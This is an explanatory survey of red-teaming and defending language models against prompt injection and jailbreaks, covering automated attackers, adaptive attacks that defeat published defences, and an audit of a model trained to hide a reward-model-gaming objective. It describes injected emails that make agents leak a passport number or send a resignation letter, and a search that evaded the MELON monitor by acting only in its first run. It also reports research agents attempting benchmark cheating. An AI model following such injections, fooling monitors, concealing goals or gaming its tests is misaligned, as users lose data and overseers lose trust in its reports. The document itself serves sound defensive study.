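Red-teaming an agent takes more preparation than red-teaming a chatbot because the attacker needs a realistic task to interrupt. Google DeepMind's Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe such a set-up in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In their main scenario, Gemini manages a user's email, and an incoming message contains instructions to send private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker.

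Google uses several search algorithms to generate prompt injections and refine them based on Gemini's responses. It runs these attacks continuously against past, current and planned versions of the model, which shows whether a new release is more vulnerable than earlier ones. The researchers warn that a more capable model is not necessarily more secure, partly because a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's.

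Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on injections from these searches, training it to carry out the user's original task despite them. This made the model more resistant without significantly reducing its abilities, although attacks could still succeed. The search can then be rerun against the fine-tuned model, so the next round is not limited to injections from the training data.

OpenAI described a similar loop for its Atlas browser in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent that operates the browser. Like GPT-Red, this attacker could test and revise its draft attacks before submitting one. It tested them in a simulator that ran the agent.

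In OpenAI's example, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's boss. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks found this way and released it to Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring, the agent's instructions and other safeguards.

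OpenAI did not publish a measured reduction in successful attacks on Atlas, so its fix is harder to judge than Google's. The company also said it did not expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for attacks, or 1,000 GPUs running for about 29 days. This figure measures effort, so its value as evidence of robustness depends on how varied the attacks were and how many still worked at the end.

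### Anthropic's Anvil

As Anthropic's safeguards improved, human testers needed more time to find serious weaknesses than the company had before a release, which gave it a practical reason to automate its red-teaming. In February 2026, it set a goal of building a system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, it met this goal on October 6, almost three months ahead of schedule.

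The resulting system, Anvil, runs many Claude sessions in parallel. Each session attacks a protected model, reads the replies and decides what to try next, though researchers can suggest starting strategies. Anthropic published the results in November. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Anthropic's post, describes three comparisons between Anvil and people.

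| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: 8 questions on each of 3 classifiers | Did better in none of the 24 cases | Did better in 23 and equally well in 1 |
| Computer security: 24 pairs of tasks and models | Tried 22 and reported success in 11 | Succeeded in all 24 |
| Revealing a model's hidden reasoning | First serious leak after about 102,200 requests | First serious leak after 435 requests |

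Anvil took 24 to 48 hours to find its biology jailbreaks, while Anthropic says the bounties ran for weeks to months. In the computer-security test, Anthropic required the protected model to complete every step of the attack. The experts had used a less protected model for some of the work in nine of their 11 successes, so only two met this requirement.

These differences are large, but the attacker's skill may not explain all of them, because Anvil has tools for checking classifier scores and outside testers may not have had the same information. Anvil also depends on a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. When Anthropic turned on the attacking model's safeguards, 97% of sessions were blocked, most of them at the first request, so an outsider with ordinary access to Claude could not easily repeat the tests.

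People also found kinds of attack that Anvil did not. Claude sorted samples of the human and Anvil biology attacks into 54 strategies, of which 30 appeared in both sets, 18 only in the human attacks and 6 only in Anvil's. The strategies found only by Anvil had a higher median score, 0.65 compared with 0.38 for those found only by people. A company that wanted the most severe known jailbreak would do well to use Anvil, but if it dropped its human testers it might miss a third of the 54 strategies.

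#### From findings to repairs

Anthropic used Anvil to improve the classifiers that stop a model from revealing its hidden reasoning. To compare versions, it built a set of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. This cut the time per comparison from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions in the same order of strength.

智东西 gives results from fixed attacks, new Anvil attacks and real traffic. For Anvil, it gives the number of requests needed before half of Anvil's sessions produced a serious leak.

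| Measure | Earlier safeguards | Later safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed against Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed against Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The fixed attacks almost stopped working, but an attacker that could adjust to the new classifiers needed only about three times as many requests. A developer who looked only at the fixed attacks would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

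The results from real traffic are useful because Anthropic did not choose those attacks. However, the company introduced other protections during the same period and says the results cannot be attributed to Anvil alone. The 79 sessions also use strategies that Anvil already had, so they are better for comparisons during development than for a final test against unforeseen attacks.

### Automated blue teams

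Models can also carry out repairs. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated alignment agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour. The agent forms a hypothesis about which feature of the request caused the failure, then proposes variations on it. For each variation, it generates 20 harmful requests and 20 similar but harmless ones, tests the model on them and uses the results to choose the next hypotheses.

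A3 then splits the hypotheses, using some for training and validation and reserving others, such as the most complicated, for the final test. This is stricter than splitting individual prompts at random. A second agent fine-tunes the model up to 30 times, adjusting the mixture of harmful, harmless and ordinary examples. It aims for a failure rate below 5% and a loss of at most one percentage point on tests of general ability, with as few false refusals as possible.

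One experiment was designed to stop Qwen 2.5 7B from agreeing with users who were wrong. On the reserved hypotheses, the repaired model failed 5.3% of the time and disagreed with users who were right 1.1% of the time. On a benchmark from other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. The two tests use different questions and scoring, but the higher rate on the external benchmark suggests that A3's own test did not cover the whole problem.

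The results of the repair also depended on the model. With the settings that worked for Qwen, training Llama 3.1 8B on a random mixture of the data reduced its score on a general-knowledge test from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary examples, but then the failure rate fell by just over two points.

#### Ten failures and 28 researchers

A3 follows a set procedure, while the automated alignment researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) can invent their own training methods. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The copies shared their results and could build on each other's code.

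The ten failures included deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection and seeking unnecessary power. For each, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closes half of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. It is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent cannot make up for ignoring one type of jailbreak by doing very well on another.

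A separate program tested each method on a held-out benchmark that the agents did not know about. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. How much the benchmark differed from training depended on the failure. For prompt injection, the benchmark moved to a new task domain, an agent using tools. For jailbreaks, it used an unfamiliar type of attack, while for power-seeking it used only new games from the same collection.

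When the agents optimised just one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which fits the idea that varied attacks discourage shortcuts. The methods chosen for further testing also reduced almost all the failures in Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns. Petri was a more independent final test than the held-out benchmark, because Chen and colleagues had used the benchmark, but not Petri, to choose the methods.

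For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and could learn from each one. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. The experiment shows that rapid iteration can be valuable, but not that the agents have better ideas.

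Repairing each of the ten failures lowered scores for following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but the pass mark allowed these drops. The test used only 200 questions, so it could reliably reject only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Detecting smaller losses would require a larger test.

The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these attempts, they reran an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In others, they disguised training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the methods the researchers reported came from confirmed cheating, but the attempts show why an automated blue team should not control its own final test.

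In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that this closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was used to produce both the score Sonnet tried to improve and the final result, so the comparison is weaker evidence of generalisation than the main experiment.

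An automated blue team also needs a measurable failure to work on. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in earlier models to attract attention. Their agents would have no score to improve for these failures.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

When a red team finds no failures, it may have missed one or there may have been none to find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking other people to find it. They called the group that trained the model the red team and the groups that investigated it the blue teams.

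The red team taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The model also exploited flaws that it had been told about but not trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The red team then trained it against revealing this aim.

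Four blue teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing the objective. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Among them, they talked to the model, searched the training data and used tools for finding meaningful patterns in the model's activations. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find the objective.

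The experiment involved only one model and four teams, so it cannot give a reliable success rate for audits. The search was also easier because the training data openly described the flaws that the model exploited. If an objective emerged during ordinary training, such documents might not exist. Still, the result supports giving auditors more access than ordinary users have, especially when a model has learned not to reveal what the auditors are looking for.

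Anthropic later automated some of this work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that investigate models, build safety tests and look for concerning behaviour. When tested, the agents uncovered hidden goals in models. Anthropic also used the agents to help audit Claude 4.

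## Attackers who adapt, and the costs of robustness

Like Anvil, a real attacker can adjust when a developer strengthens a defence. The prompts in a fixed attack set are written before the defence exists, so they can't be adjusted to it. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs the attack around it. Suppose a filter blocks every email containing the phrase "ignore previous instructions". If all 200 emails in the test set contain that phrase, the filter gets a perfect score, but an attacker who knows how it works can choose other words.

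### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

- Three of the defences add instructions or markers to the prompt: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO.
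- Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.
- Four put a separate filter around the model: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
- Two rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about: Data Sentinel and MELON.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. In one method, they gave a language model a description of how the defence worked and used reinforcement learning to train it to write attacks. In another, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per test case. They also used a gradient-based search and held a contest with more than 500 participants.

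All three trained defences failed. Attacks succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of attacks, but the rewriting search reached 96%.

The table gives results for some of the models and defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, travel and similar tasks. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark. The median covers only the test cases where the search succeeded.

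| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B after Meta SecAlign training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39.2% |
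| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72.2% |

Part of the gap between the two attack columns exists because the search had hundreds of tries and the template did not. Information about the defence also helped the search. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the second run. With that information, it produced injections that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

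Even these searches missed attacks that people found. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

All three trained defences learned from attacks their developers had largely prepared in advance. Meta SecAlign's developers trained it on template injections outside agent tasks, so AgentDojo tested it on both a new attack method and a new task domain. Nasr and colleagues argue that training has produced meaningful robustness only when it searches for new attacks as it goes, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. They did not test latent adversarial training, self-play or a model trained against GPT-Red, so their results are a reason to test those methods with adaptive attacks, not evidence that they fail.

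### The effort an attack takes

One reply is that a defence can be useful even if attackers can eventually break it. Meta SecAlign raised the median number of queries an attack needed from 14 to 37, which would barely slow a determined attacker. If a defence raised the number to several thousand, a company would have time to notice the failed attempts and suspend the account.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much it would cost. They argue that a defence is not truly secure if an attacker with a group of GPUs can break it in a day. That is the right standard when one success could be very harmful, or when an attacker can publish a working prompt for others to reuse. For spam or petty fraud, raising the attacker's costs may be enough.

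### Safeguards outside the model

Another reply is that companies don't rely on the model alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring in addition to alignment training. Such layers can make a single attempt much less likely to succeed. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. VentureBeat reports that safeguards for the later Opus 4.8 cut an adaptive attacker's success rate in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09% per attempt.

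The benefit may shrink when the attacker keeps trying. According to VentureBeat, when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Filters can also share the model's weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues used a filter's confidence score to guide their search and found text that got past the filter and still misled the agent.

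A stricter defence makes the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so the text cannot add new actions. Nasr and colleagues left out such defences because the attacks would have been guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. The drawback is that many useful tasks require the agent to read something before deciding what to do.

### Repeated attempts

In one contest challenge, only 0.4% of submissions got past MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low success rate per attempt protects a system only if attackers can't make many attempts. GPT-Red succeeded in roughly 3.8% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in the contest scenarios. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 32% in 10 independent attempts and 98% in 100.

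Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Some goals are harder than others, which makes the true figure lower. Suppose attacks succeed 7.5% of the time on half the goals and 0.1% of the time on the other half. The average is still 3.8%, but with 100 attempts per goal, an attacker almost always succeeds on the easier goals and succeeds on only about 10% of the harder ones. The overall rate is therefore 55%, not 98%.

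An attacker who learns from failed attempts is more likely to succeed. If an attacker pursuing one of the harder goals fails 50 times and then finds an approach that works on 5% of attempts, the chance of success within 100 attempts rises from about 10% to 93%.

Published results can be compared with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from the system card that Schneier quotes.

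| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

Every measured rate is lower than it would be if attempts were independent, so differences in difficulty seem to have had more effect than any learning by the attacker. But attackers have little chance to learn in tests that use attacks collected in advance, such as Gray Swan's benchmark, so these tests may underestimate what a patient attacker could do to a particular model.

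### Current figures

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones, but their published rates measure different things. The figures below for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's system card, and those for Claude Opus 5 from Schneier and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan has also launched an independent tracker, whose results appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

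| Model | Attacks | Success rate | How counted | Outside safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's indirect injections | 0.21% | Per query | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests | 8.5% | Within 15 attempts | On |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% | Per attempt | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 2.0% | Within 15 attempts | Unclear |
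| Claude Opus 5 | Browser attacks in 129 scenarios | 0% | Across all scenarios | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 2.3% | Within 15 attempts | Unclear |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia | Gray Swan's tracker | 94.3% | Within 15 attempts | Unclear |

Astra's two rates differ by a factor of 40 because they come from different numbers of attempts, different sources of attacks and possibly different safeguards. The rates within 15 attempts also come from different sets of attacks, so they are not a reliable way to rank Astra, Opus 5 and Gemini.

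Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its system card. On Gray Swan's tracker, Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. Failure rates can vary widely within one model family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a score that implies a failure rate of 2.87%, nearly 14 times Astra's if the two tests are the same.

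OpenAI tests jailbreaks separately, without its production safeguards. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had not supplied training data. It also tested Astra against unfamiliar attackers that adjust over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if every attempt within the attacker's budget failed. Astra did better than earlier models, which is more relevant evidence of generalisation than a result on known prompts. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

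These figures will become outdated as attackers change their methods. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training often makes a model worse at ordinary tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues' ResNet-50, for example, lost 20 points of accuracy on unaltered photographs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss can be unavoidable. Their proof uses an artificial task in which the most accurate evidence is also the easiest for an attacker to reverse.

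Suppose one feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the correct label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are much noisier, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages only these noisy features is right 99.9% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves each average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. This attack is too small to flip the single strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. The theorem applies to every classifier for this task. One with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much data it trains on.

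The proof does not show that photographs have this structure. People still recognise a photograph after an imperceptible change, which suggests that photographs contain enough robust evidence for high accuracy. The 20-point loss may therefore depend partly on the network, the amount of data and the training method.

### Measuring over-refusal

In chatbots, the usual side effect of robustness training is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. Benchmarks such as XSTest show which requests a model answers and which it refuses, but their questions are much harder to judge than typical requests, so the refusal rate does not estimate how often the model refuses ordinary users.

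A company can estimate from real traffic how often a classifier blocks harmless requests, but even a low rate can produce many mistaken blocks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it correctly blocks 990 and wrongly blocks 4,995, so about five blocks in six are mistakes. Cutting the error rate on harmless requests to 0.05% reduces the mistakes to about a third of all blocks.

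The total number of blocks doesn't show how many were mistakes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are equally robust. If they are, most of the eliminated blocks were probably mistakes, but checking this would require people to review samples of both blocked and allowed requests.

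A model's own refusals also need to be counted separately from blocks by the classifiers around it. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 rarely refuses benign requests, but it also gave the model's classifiers a wider safety margin while it works on their false positives. A classifier could therefore block a benign request that the model would have answered. Fable 5.2 makes such mistakes less disruptive by passing blocked cybersecurity and biology requests to another Claude model.

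Evaluating defences for agents also requires measuring task completion, because a defence can ruin a task without refusing anything. Nasr and colleagues found that PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent from 74.2% to 39.2%, so much of its apparent security came with a loss of legitimate work.

### Computing

Training with a seven-step PGD attack takes about eight gradient computations per update instead of one. For language models, the computation ranges from less than half a day on one GPU for targeted LAT to the amount used to train GPT-Red.

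Safeguards that run alongside the model add computation to every use. MELON has to run the agent twice. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for misaligned behaviour and describes the computation required as significant. Training a more robust model may take less computation over time if it lets the developer run fewer of these checks, but an adaptive attacker would then have fewer layers to defeat.

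### Whether the trade-off is inherent

A model or classifier can err by blocking benign requests or by allowing harmful ones, and moving its refusal threshold reduces one error but increases the other. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after jailbreak resistance had declined. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5.1's classifiers would block some benign uses in return for a wider safety margin. Opus 5.5 shows the opposite tradeoff, since it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than the other models in Anthropic's comparison but refused malicious requests less often.

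Better training can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Astra is also more capable, so the improvement may not come from the safety training alone. Experiments that change only the training provide stronger evidence that poor training causes some of the loss. In Liu and colleagues' self-play study, for instance, mixing in ordinary fine-tuning prevented a loss of conversational quality.

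Meta SecAlign completed 73.2% of ordinary tasks after training, up from 56.7% before, so training against attacks doesn't have to reduce usefulness. However, the training gave so little protection against adaptive attacks that we can't tell from this result whether strong robustness is also possible without reducing usefulness.

Some of the trade-off will remain however good the training is, because two people can send the same request for different reasons. Suppose 95 security engineers and 5 criminals ask for help exploiting the same software flaw, in identical words. If the model has only those words to go on, it must either refuse everyone, including the engineers, or help everyone, including the criminals. Telling them apart requires information about the user, which more adversarial training cannot supply. Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions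 than Fable, and OpenAI makes Astra more cautious for accounts it considers high-risk.
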